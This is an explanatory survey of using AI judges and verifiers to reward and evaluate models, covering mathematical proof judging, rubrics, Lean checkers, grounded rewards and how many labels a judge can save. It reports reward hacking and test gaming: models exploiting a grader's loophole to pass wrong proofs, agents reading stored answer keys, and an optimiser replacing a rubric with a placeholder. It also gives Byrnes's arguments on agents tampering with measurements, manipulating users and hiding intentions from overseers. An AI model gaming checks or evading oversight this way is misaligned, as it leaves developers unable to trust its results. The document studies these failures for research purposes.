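Although the last two rounds of labelling were automatic, the training still relied on people. They wrote the scoring rules, scored the first proofs, scored the analyses used to train the meta-verifier, and labelled harder proofs in the early rounds. The base model had also learned from human mathematics. Shao and colleagues do not compare the final model with one that stopped before the two automatic rounds, so their results don't show how much those rounds added.

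In principle, the automatic rounds can still improve the judge, because computation alone can establish whether a proof is valid. The method requires flaws to be easier to confirm than to find, so that the model can produce reliable labels for proofs it usually misjudges.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, tested gpt-oss-120b as a judge of research-level proofs. Its AUC was 0.68 when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged whether one specific objection was fatal. Taking more votes on whole proofs helped only at first.

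Nie and colleagues therefore built a judge in two parts. One part splits the proof into ever smaller pieces and looks for errors in each, and the other checks every error the first part reports. When this judge and ordinary voting were both set to reject no more than 5% of valid proofs, the judge left experts 52% fewer invalid proofs to review on problems from the Putnam competition and 34% fewer on research-level problems. Training the part that checks errors raised these reductions to 83% and 41%.

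Repeated checking is thus a reasonable answer to the circularity objection for flaws that the judge sometimes notices. Like sharpening a policy, it makes rare successes common but cannot reinforce successes that never occur.

### A flaw that the judge never notices

If the judge consistently misses a certain kind of flaw, all n analyses will miss it, and the proof will be labelled correct however large n is (the last row of the labelling table). Meta-verification doesn't help, because it examines only the flaws that an analysis reports. Under its instructions, an analysis that finds no flaws counts as reasonable "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof.

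The next judge then trains on the flawed proof as an example of a correct one. The policy gets the full reward for such proofs, so it writes more of them. The reward for honesty would also discourage the policy from reporting real errors that the judge misses, because it measures only whether the policy's self-assessment agrees with the judge. If the policy detects the flaw and scores its own proof 0 while the judge gives it 1, the policy gets 0.76. If it scores the proof 1, it gets 1.

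A later NVIDIA system provides evidence that models share such blind spots. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained a 550-billion-parameter model with DeepSeek's proof reward, without its self-assessment term. Their system combined three versions of the model and accepted a proof only if all 16 readings by two of the versions gave it full marks. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official graders gave the system 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal.

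The system's own judges had estimated about 32 points, as had a separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The whole difference came from two problems on which the official graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues call this a "shared blind spot" in judging by models. The difference was only two points, but the jury's models came from three other companies and still made much the same mistake.

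They also audited 300 proofs to see how strict the panel should be.

| Readings that must give full marks | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

Rejecting a correct proof does little harm during a search, since the system keeps the proof and can improve it, whereas accepting a wrong one ends the search. Combining two versions of the model also helped, because one version rejected six of the eight wrong proofs that the other accepted. But one wrong proof got full marks in all 24 readings by the three versions, although a simple counterexample refutes its conclusion. The real rate of wrong acceptances may be higher than 1.1%, because the audit treated the jury's marks as correct and so missed any flaw that the jury missed.

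Revision can also lead a model to wrong proofs that its grader accepts. Dang and colleagues describe an earlier system in which a model kept rewriting its proofs until its own grader passed them. On 28 of 30 hard problems, its final proof got full marks in five separate gradings, but most of these proofs were completely wrong. The model had found a logical loophole in the grader's instructions.

Their remedy is to take a doubtful claim out of the proof and give it to fresh copies of the model without the persuasive argument around it. Some copies try to prove the claim and others try to prove the opposite. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system scored 87.6% on the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench for about $9 a problem, compared with 61.9% for DeepSeekMath-V2. Part of the difference is due to the newer model, and an automatic grader with reference solutions gave the 87.6% score. The remedy also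 can't correct an error that every copy of the model shares. That requires an outside check, such as a human expert or a machine-checked proof.

### Proof judges in 2026

Other researchers have looked for cheaper ways to label proofs without trusting models completely. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had three models make five judgments of each proof and kept only the proofs on which all five agreed. It then divided these proofs into 30 groups by the problem's source and how a model had written the proof, and people checked a small sample from each group. Twelve groups failed this check, even though the models had been unanimous. In the groups that passed, people agreed with 94.3% of the labels.

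The audit took less than 100 hours, while checking every proof by hand would have taken at least 1,200. The resulting 32-billion-parameter judge graded 82.4% of a human-labelled test set correctly, compared with 75% for GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two of the models that had supplied its labels. A judge can therefore outperform models that label its training data if the developers filter out unreliable labels. The high failure rate among the groups suggests that fully automatic labelling may be unreliable, although DeepSeek's procedure checks each reported flaw and this procedure did not.

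The reward for training such a judge depends only on a yes or no at the end of a long text, so even random verdicts are rewarded about half the time. Yang and colleagues found that once the judge began to write repetitive or garbled analyses that happened to end in the right verdict, it often degenerated within 5 to 10 steps. They added another model that withholds the reward when the text is garbled.

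*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu et al., 2026) tested judges on 888 expert-graded proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. GPT-5.5 accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones, for a J of 0.52. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones, for a J of 0.34. The judges sometimes reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. When correct verdicts counted only if the explanation was sound, GPT-5.5's rejection rate on invalid proofs fell to 55.1%.

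Among 11 models, those that wrote better proofs also rejected more invalid proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.78. But they tended to reject more valid ones too, so skill at proving was only weakly related to overall skill at judging. GPT-5.5 often rejected valid proofs for trivial omissions or unusual notation. A lab therefore can't assume that a better prover will be a better judge.

Specialised training helped more. Kong and colleagues started with a 35-billion-parameter model whose J was 0.28 on 94 held-out proofs. Rewarding correct verdicts raised J to 0.33, and rewarding sound reasons as well raised it to 0.38. Meta-verification improved the verdicts here, perhaps because the meta-verifier could compare each analysis with an expert's notes. The largest gain came after they added about 1,200 repaired proofs to give the judge more valid examples. The final judge graded each proof eight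 times and accepted it only if all eight verdicts were positive. Its J was 0.64, compared with 0.43 for GPT-5.5 on the same proofs.

The rule of rejecting a proof after a single objection comes from *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). If a judge notices a flaw in one reading out of ten, a majority vote will nearly always miss it, but ten readings under this rule will catch it 65% of the time. In the paper's experiments, majority voting hardly improved the judges, while the stricter rule kept improving them with more readings.

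Huang and colleagues also examined proofs that human graders had marked correct but a judge model had rejected. Gemini 3 Pro had found a critical error that the graders missed in 8 of 10 such cases. GPT-5 had found a critical error in 9 of 20 cases and a minor one in another 9, while 18 of 20 objections by a much smaller Qwen model were nonsense. The best judges therefore already find some errors that human graders miss, and training a judge only to match the graders' labels would teach it to miss those errors too.

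Judges still do less well at assigning partial credit. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in solutions to six olympiad problems and asked 20 models to mark each solution out of seven. Two human experts agreed at 0.76, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and no model matched the human marks as closely. The test had only 48 solutions, and it measured how closely a judge follows a marking scheme, which is a different skill from spotting an error that would invalidate a new proof.

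By October 2026, researchers were using proof judges on new mathematics. Nie and colleagues ran theirs on 11 OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in each that OpenAI's internal models had missed. This suggests that a separately built judge can catch some mistakes another system misses, even if models from different developers miss some of the same ones. They also added their judge to a system that solves research problems, and it helped settle three open conjectures related to the Langlands program, a major area of modern mathematics. There was no answer key for these conjectures, and human experts confirmed the proofs.

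## Giving the judge information the policy lacks

Repeated checking cannot help a judge catch a flaw that it always misses. Developers can instead give the judge information it could not have derived on its own, such as the correct answer to a question or the output of a program. A judge no more capable than the policy can then grade the policy accurately. The theorem about closed loops also no longer applies, because the judge receives information from outside the two models.

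Information the policy lacks can matter more than the choice of judge. In an experiment in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, three judges had to decide whether claims agreed with a source document. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. Without the document, the best of the three had a balanced accuracy of 0.587, where guessing would give 0.5. With the document, the worst of them scored 0.775.

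For example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. A system retrieved three passages and replied that the cost could not be determined from them. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts, since it was fluent and suitably cautious. When the judge also saw the passages, it identified one that gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

Sources of information differ in how much they depend on people. Somebody has to write a reference answer, but an experiment can produce a result that nobody expected. The limit of the judge's extra knowledge also depends on where that knowledge came from.

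### Reference answers

A judge with a reference answer only has to decide whether two answers agree, for example whether 0.5 is the same as 1/2. Even a weak judge can usually do this when a question has one right answer, so its J can be close to 1 on problems it could not solve itself. Some judges still fail, like the one that accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer.

The reference also has to be right. If it is wrong, the judge rejects every right answer to that question and accepts answers that repeat the mistake, so J is negative and training teaches the mistake. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case from automated contract review in which one language model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions and the system kept the versions that scored best. This process changes a prompt rather than a model's parameters, but it can exploit a faulty score in much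 the same way as training. The software that loaded the human reviewers' decisions had reversed some of them, and the process deleted correct compliance rules because this improved agreement with the false labels.

The judge's advantage disappears if the policy can get the reference. Some of Wahi's agents found and read answer keys stored in their working environment. They passed every test, although their true success rate was 68%.

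An essay or a piece of advice has no single right answer, but an example of a good one can still help a judge as a reference. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, found that references written by frontier models made weaker judges much more accurate, and that references written by people could improve stronger judges too. They then had two small models grade answers with the help of references, and trained each model on its own grades. Llama-3-8B reached 73.1% on AlpacaEval and 58.7% on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks on which another model compares chatbots' answers. Qwen2.5-7B reached 70.0% and 74.1%.

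This worked better than grading without references, and better than training the models to imitate the references. A judge can in principle recognise an answer that is better than the reference, so a model trained with one could surpass whoever wrote the references, which imitation doesn't allow. But the final grader was also a model, so some of the gain may have come from learning to write what such graders score highly.

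A reference can also mislead the judge. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a judge looked for errors in summaries of news articles. Showing it the article increased its precision, the share of its complaints that were about real errors. Adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that increase. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.552 with the reference summary alone and 0.565 with neither the article nor the reference. Two good summaries of one article may cover different facts, so the judge probably mistook harmless differences for errors. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

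The judge's knowledge of each question is limited to what the writer of the reference knew. The policy can go further, because it can apply methods it learned on solved problems to unsolved ones. For some questions, developers can also produce the reference without solving the problem. They can multiply two large prime numbers, keep the primes as the reference and ask the policy to factor the product, even if nobody could have factored it. But few questions can be constructed backwards from the answer. References from a stronger model are also of little use to a lab whose policy is already the strongest model available.

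### Rubrics

A rubric describes what a good answer to one question would contain, without giving the answer itself. Suppose a parent asks what to do about a child's fever. A doctor might write a rubric worth 5 points for asking the child's age, 3 for listing the signs that call for urgent care and 2 for advising against aspirin. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a simple way to compute the reward is

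reward = points for criteria met / total points

An answer that asks the child's age and advises against aspirin, but leaves out the warning signs, would get 0.7. The judge only has to see whether the answer advises against aspirin, so it doesn't need to know why aspirin can be dangerous for a child with a fever.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of turning rubrics into rewards for medical and scientific questions against the usual method, in which a judge simply rates each answer on a scale. The best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. These gains are relative, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 0.30 to about 0.39.

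The smaller gain, on GPQA-Diamond, may be the better evidence of improved ability. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, which favors a policy that has learned to cover whatever a rubric is likely to mention. GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice, so covering more points doesn't raise the score.

Rubrics also made smaller judges more reliable and reduced the difference between judges of different sizes, as we would expect if the rubric supplies knowledge that a small judge lacks.

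It also means the rubric author's knowledge limits the reward. If the policy suggests a rare illness that the doctor did not consider, the suggestion earns no reward, even if it is the most valuable part of the answer. A rubric can also make good judges reward worse answers, as it did with the padded medical answers in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues.

Improving a judge by rewriting its rubric is also hard. Wahi revised a code-quality judge's rubric over six rounds to bring its ratings closer to experts' ratings. Progress stalled, and the only reliable improvement came from a rule about the order in which the judge wrote its output.

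### Documents, tools and running code

A judge that can look things up or run programs needs less help from people on each question. It may need only limited information. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a judge that saw only the most relevant 11% of a source found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source. In the same paper, a small model that only checks whether one statement follows from another found slightly more errors than a general-purpose language model did (92.7% against 91.5%), with a quarter fewer false alarms. However, the small model did little better than chance on summaries, which paraphrase their source.

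When a judge lacks the necessary information, following its advice can be worse than having no advice. In one experiment, a model had to write texts that met constraints, then revised them after different kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | Constraints met after revision |
|---|---|
| None, first draft only | 84% |
| Comments from a judge that could not see the task | 70% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% |
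| A correct list of the constraints that had failed | 90% |

Further rounds of comments from the uninformed judge made the texts even worse. A judge that saw the user's request but not the constraints did nearly as much damage. The experiment involved no training, but a reward from such a judge would push a policy in the same direction. The experimenters wrote down their predictions beforehand, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the standard they had set. Most of their theory's numerical predictions failed, so their measurements deserve more weight than the theory.

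A judge can run a program to see what it does, which is more reliable than only reading the code. A judge reading a sorting program may not notice that it fails on an empty list, but running it on one will show the failure. Test suites also have errors, and somebody has to choose what to test, but that person doesn't need to know how to write the best program. If the reward is measured speed, a program that runs twice as fast gets a higher reward even if no expert understands why it is faster. Human knowledge then limits what developers decide to measure, but not how high a program can score.

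Developers also have to decide what happens when the judge and the measurement disagree. In Wahi's system, a change to the instructions needs approval from both the judge and a set of mechanical checks, so the judge cannot overrule a mechanical rejection. The system then runs the tests again and keeps the change only if the pass rate hasn't fallen. Wahi also plants test cases that no honest agent could pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating.

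Mechanical checks can still go wrong. In an early version of the system, the optimising model replaced a judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the software set every rating to a default of 3 out of 5. The defaults happened to be closer to the experts' ratings than the judge's real ratings had been, with an average error of 0.92 points instead of 0.96, so the system adopted the placeholder as an improvement.

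### Proof checkers

With a proof checker, people only have to state a theorem and its definitions in a language such as Lean, and the program checks any proof the policy submits. Nobody needs to know the proof beforehand, or even whether the theorem is true. Barring bugs, the checker accepts every complete formal proof and rejects everything else, however confidently worded, so J is 1.

Mathematicians also value formal proofs in their own work, because these proofs reduce their need to take results on trust. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that no researcher can personally verify every result that new work depends on, so mathematicians tend to rely on people they know and journals they trust.

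A proof checker has two main drawbacks as a source of reward. The formal statement may not express what its author meant, in which case a policy could earn the full reward by proving something trivial. The checker also gives no credit for a nearly complete proof, so the policy learns nothing from a promising attempt if every attempt in the group fails.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof shows that training with a proof checker can work despite these drawbacks. According to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proof system. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Silver and Sutton write that it learned to prove theorems quite differently from the way people do.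 The checker would accept any valid proof, whether or not it resembled the human ones.

### Mathematics in 2026

During 2026, AI systems settled a series of problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. At first, people checked the results. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that this took only a straightforward query to a chatbot. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, commenting at OpenAI's request, wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to the standard of a top journal.

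In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture had been found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture concerns when a map defined by polynomials can be reversed. Like the factors of 8,051, the counterexample was much easier to check than to find. Other mathematicians had verified it by the next morning, according to Fortune (2026), and Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* says it was easy to verify because it was short.

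Long proofs are harder to check in this way, and Lean became more important as such proofs accumulated. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least ten years. An internal version of the model Astra found the arguments, using tokens that would have cost about $2,000 at an existing model's prices. People wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model then translated each one into Lean. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, checking the translation requires reading twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported on the results again in September, when OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

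That month, an internal OpenAI model also settled the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, with a proof certified in Lean. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* recounts rumours about the proof's origins, which OpenAI denied. The result built on earlier human work, and Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story were the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. A policy can therefore use a good deal of human knowledge to find a proof, even when the checker that rewards it doesn't depend on human knowledge of that proof.

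The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, and in December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any smooth space with the same topology as the ordinary four-dimensional sphere must also match it smoothly. One exotic sphere, a space that matches the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly, is enough to refute it. Mathematicians can't try every possible smooth correspondence, so they compare an invariant, a quantity that must be the same for any two spaces that match smoothly. If it differs, no smooth correspondence exists.

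OpenAI published six papers with two different ways of doing this. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the proof in Lean counts objects from mathematical physics called nonabelian monopoles. It proves the conjecture false, using only Lean's standard axioms and leaving no steps unproved. 新智元's *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not yet run the check when it published the code. An outside website ran it the next day, in 74 minutes.

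The lead paper instead uses an invariant based on Khovanov homology, which comes from the study of knots. Kim Morrison, who helped develop the tools it uses, was delighted by the result, but notes in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that this argument has no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison has started to write one and invited others to have their own AI systems work on it. The existing Lean proof also leaves out other results in the papers, including the existence of infinitely many exotic spheres. The monopole proof is enough to disprove the conjecture even if the Khovanov argument or these other results turn out to be wrong.

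### What trained these models

There is no public evidence that training with a judge produced these results. OpenAI's account of its ten advances describes how people and the model wrote up and formalised the arguments, but not how OpenAI trained the model. Lean verified the arguments after the model had found them, so it did not necessarily supply the rewards that made them possible. OpenAI has not disclosed which model wrote the December papers. 新智元 reports that by then OpenAI's public collection contained 736 manuscripts on 376 groups of results, most of them from a single unreleased model that used about three hours of computing per result.

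A little more is known about an earlier OpenAI model, which reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alex Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown say they used general-purpose reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify, and did not rely on formal proof tools. A judge model is an obvious candidate for the source of reward on such tasks, but that is an inference. OpenAI may also have trained its 2026 models differently.

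The evidence for each kind of reward is therefore uneven. AlphaProof learned from a proof checker and DeepSeekMath-V2 from a judge model, but both showed their ability mainly on contest problems. Other models have gone beyond everything mathematicians had achieved, but their training is the least well known.

### Results in the world

Most questions outside mathematics cannot be stated in Lean, but developers can sometimes wait and see what happens when people act on the policy's answer. Silver and Sutton argue that this is the way past human level. They write that human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences, "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", because an agent can't learn a better strategy if the rater fails to appreciate it.

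Their alternative is a grounded reward, which measures an action's effects, such as exam results for a tutor, resting heart rate for a health adviser or tensile strength for a system that designs materials. People can also supply a grounded reward, for example by eating a cake and reporting how it tastes. An expert who grades the cake from its recipe alone is prejudging it. A recipe that any expert would have rejected can still earn a high reward from someone who eats the cake.

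The argument also applies to judge models. Silver and Sutton imagine that an agent trained on human reasoning might have explained the physical world in terms of gods a thousand years ago, and in Newtonian terms three hundred years ago. A judge trained on the same writings would presumably have approved, and a stronger judge might have approved too, with better arguments. People moved beyond each way of thinking by forming and testing hypotheses. On this view, a stronger judge can improve the policy only as far as existing knowledge allows, unless the judge has access to new observations.

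Silver and Sutton offer an argument and a research programme but no experiments on open-ended tasks. Their best evidence comes from games, where AlphaZero discovered new strategies for chess and Go by playing against itself. They acknowledge that such systems did not progress from simulations with one precise reward to the real world, where there are many goals and they are vaguely defined.

To handle vague goals, Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs a single number as the reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the user later reports being dissatisfied, developers can use this to adjust the network. The network is in effect a judge that receives measurements as well as text, and that people occasionally correct. Silver and Sutton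 hope that a small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning.

Testing answers in the real world is slow. A judge can grade a group of eight answers in minutes, but trying eight fitness plans takes weeks and eight willing people, whose heart rates may change for unrelated reasons. Plans to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere can't be tested side by side, because they would all affect the same atmosphere. Simulators are faster, and Silver and Sutton mention one for materials. But a simulator contains only the physics that its builders knew and included, so a policy trained on it may again be limited by human knowledge, or may learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

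### What a grounded reward leaves out

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Steven Byrnes objects that an accurate measurement can still fail to capture what people want. Byrnes, who works on how to make reinforcement learning agents care about human welfare, agrees with Silver and Sutton that agents which learn mainly from experience could become superhuman, but disagrees with them about what those agents would try to do.

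If the reward for improving someone's fitness is the step count on a wearable tracker, an agent could earn more by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward for teaching Spanish is an exam result, the agent could bribe or threaten the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to force or manipulate the user into expressing satisfaction. Each measurement is grounded in the sense Silver and Sutton intend, but the agent raises it in a way nobody wanted.

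Byrnes expects them to reply that user feedback would adjust the mixture of measurements over time. Suppose the reward can combine a hundred measurements in any proportions, and feedback selects the proportions. Byrnes argues that if every combination leads a powerful agent to do something dangerous, a better way of choosing among the combinations does not help.

A second part of the objection is that an agent may come to want something other than its reward. Many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although taking it would be highly rewarding. An agent may similarly pursue goals it picked up during training, even when something else would earn more reward. Even a perfect reward function could therefore produce an agent with the wrong goals.

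Developers currently handle such problems by watching what an agent does, switching it off if necessary and changing the reward. Byrnes thinks this will work until an agent is good enough at planning to hide its intentions or prevent its developers from intervening. The objection applies mainly to future agents that get almost all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. Byrnes considers today's language models less worrying because they learn most of their behaviour from human writing.

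*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that the reward functions of future agents will be written in code, which makes it hard to express instructions such as a ban on tampering with the tracker. A judge model can follow such instructions in ordinary language, and developers could include a learned judge in the code, but Byrnes thinks the agent would still exploit the reward in a different way. The experiments on fooled judges support this point. They don't support his much stronger prediction that a capable agent would turn against its users, for which he relies on argument.

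Exceeding human ability is also in tension with staying under human control. Silver and Sutton want agents to find effective strategies no human would have thought of. Byrnes points out that other researchers at DeepMind, working on a training method called MONA, treat long-term strategies that people don't understand as a danger. Rewarding only results encourages such strategies, whereas a judge that has to approve each step could rule them out, along with the new discoveries.

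### Open-ended tasks

Many open-ended tasks have neither a formal proof to check nor a result that developers can easily measure. Wahi had this problem when testing the judge of code quality, because the test needed reliable ratings to compare with the judge's. Senior engineers rated 15 directories of code and settled their disagreements by consensus. Wahi then tuned a strong model until its ratings were within 0.3 points of theirs on average, and used it to rate the other 39 directories.

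For most of the test, the reference was therefore another model's opinion. Wahi admits that the paper argues against this arrangement, but the alternative was to have no test.

The judges tended to overrate code with a clean structure, good names and helpful comments, and gave too little weight to faults that appear only when the code runs. Running the code can expose some of those faults, but it can't show whether the code is easy to read. The only reference for readability is still what people think, or a model's imitation of it.

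## Measuring a model that may be better than its judge

After training against a judge, a policy usually scores higher with that judge, whether or not it has become better at the task. Suppose the policy is right half the time, and the judge approves 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The judge then approves 60% of all answers. After training, it approves 80%. If the judge's rates for right and wrong answers have not changed, the policy is now right 83% of the time. But if the policy has only learned to write more convincing wrong answers, so that the judge approves 70% of them, it is still right half the time.

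Human graders who miss the same errors couldn't tell these two cases apart either. To do so, developers need reliable verdicts (labels) on at least some of the answers from a source other than the judge.

### Correcting the score with labels

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that raw judge scores overstate the accuracy of weak models and understate that of strong ones. If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers (TPR 0.9) and 30% of wrong ones (FPR 0.3), a model that is always wrong scores 30% and one that is always right scores 90%. With this judge, the score is too high for models whose true accuracy is below 75% and too low for those above it.

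If developers know the judge's error rates, they can undo this with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

accuracy = (approval − FPR) / J

An approval rate of 80% gives an estimated accuracy of (0.8 − 0.3) / 0.6, or 83%, which is correct only if the FPR is still 0.3. Developers have to estimate the error rates from labelled answers, and dividing by J magnifies any mistake in those estimates. For a policy that is right half the time, 200 labels split evenly between right and wrong answers leave a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of other answers. Ignoring the judge and averaging the labels of 200 randomly chosen answers would leave a margin of about 7 points.

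The formula is still attractive because developers could label one model's answers and reuse the error rates for other models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can make a comparison between models much less accurate. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind (95% interval: 19 to 49). The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so no single correction could work for both models.

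When Fiedler used separate labels for each model and a different correction method, Gemma came out ahead, but by about three times the true margin. A policy is in effect a different model after training, since training can greatly change the judge's error rates. Labels from before training therefore can't safely correct a score from after it. Even a suitable correction may be too imprecise to use. In one comparison in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the interval for the corrected difference between two conditions ran from −0.146 to +0.197.

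### How many labels a judge can save

Developers want to label a few answers, have the judge grade thousands more, and combine their labels with the judge's grades. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) derives an upper limit on how much this can reduce the number of labels they need.

Let the truth about an answer be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let the verdict be 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if not. A method called prediction-powered inference starts with the average of the labels and adjusts it:

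estimate = average label − λ × (approval on labelled answers − approval on all answers)

If the judge approves more of the labelled answers than of the rest, the labelled sample was probably a lucky one, and the formula lowers the estimate. The number λ controls the size of the adjustment. Chance differences between the samples are as likely to be positive as negative in the long run, so the estimate is unbiased whatever the judge's faults. With n labels and a practically unlimited number of verdicts, its variance is

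variance = (Var(truth) − 2λ × Cov(truth, verdict) + λ² × Var(verdict)) / n

This is smallest when λ = Cov(truth, verdict) / Var(verdict). Substituting that value gives

variance = Var(truth) × (1 − r²) / n

where r is the correlation between the verdict and the truth. Without a judge, the variance would be Var(truth) / n. The judge therefore makes n labels as informative as n / (1 − r²) labels would be without it:

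saving = 1 / (1 − r²)

Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better with yes/no verdicts and randomly chosen labelled answers.

For a yes/no judge, r is the same quantity as the Matthews correlation coefficient that Kenton and colleagues tracked during debate training. If a is the policy's accuracy and q is the share of answers that the judge accepts, then

r² = J² × a(1 − a) / (q(1 − q))

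Take a judge that is right 90% of the time on both right and wrong answers, so that J is 0.8.

| Policy's accuracy | Share accepted | r² | Saving | Labels that replace 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.64 | 2.8 | 360 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.39 | 1.6 | 610 |
| 99% | 0.89 | 0.07 | 1.07 | 934 |

The judge is equally accurate in all three rows, but it becomes less useful as the policy improves. If the policy is right on 500 of 1,000 questions, the judge rejects 450 wrong answers and 50 right ones, so a rejection is strong evidence of an error. If the policy is right on 900, the judge rejects 90 wrong answers and 90 right ones, so a rejected answer is as likely to be right as wrong.

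*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the simplest version of the method, which is equivalent to fixing λ at 1. For the policy that is right 90% of the time, the best λ is about 0.49, and fixing it at 1 would make the estimate slightly less precise than using the labels alone.

The main theorem covers the case where the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the policy's answers are. Then r² is at most 0.5, so developers still need at least half as many labels as they would without a judge, however many verdicts they collect. The saving approaches a factor of 2 only if the judge never accepts a wrong answer and both models are almost always right.

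A better judge raises the limit gradually. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the policy, the saving is at most a factor of 4, and if it makes a tenth as many, at most 20. Dorner and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers. Yes/no verdicts saved less than a factor of 2 in every case except one, where leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped a little.

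### How a weaker judge can reverse a ranking

Developers often only want to know which of two models is better. This would be easy if a judge's bias were the same for every model, but a judge that grades by its own beliefs penalises a better model whenever the model is right and the judge is wrong.

Suppose a judge can correctly answer 80 of 100 yes/no questions, and it grades models by comparing their answers with its own. Model A answers the same 80 correctly, plus 5 more. Model B answers those 80 correctly, plus 15 more. Model A matches the judge on the 80 questions that both get right and the 15 that both get wrong, so it scores 95. Model B matches on 80 and 5, so it scores 85. The true scores are 85 for Model A and 95 for Model B, so the judge ranks the worse model higher, and it would rank a perfect model below both, with a score of 80.

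Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens on questions with two possible answers when every model gets right everything the judge gets right. Real models fit that condition only roughly. Llama 3 70B answers 79% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly. When it supplied the answer key for the ten best models, their ranking changed a lot but did not reverse. With a simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its mistakes at random, the ranking barely changed.

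A judge that usually agrees with the truth can therefore still rank models wrongly. If it agrees 90% of the time, it could overrate one model by 10 points and underrate another by 10. Without further assumptions, it can reliably rank only models that are more than 20 points apart, and leading models often differ by a few points at most.

### What the limit does not cover

The theorem is about measuring a model, not training one. A judge that accepts 55% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones would save less than 1% of the labels needed to measure a policy that is right 90% of the time. In the theory of J, training with the same judge could still make that policy always right, if there are enough training steps and the judge's errors are random.

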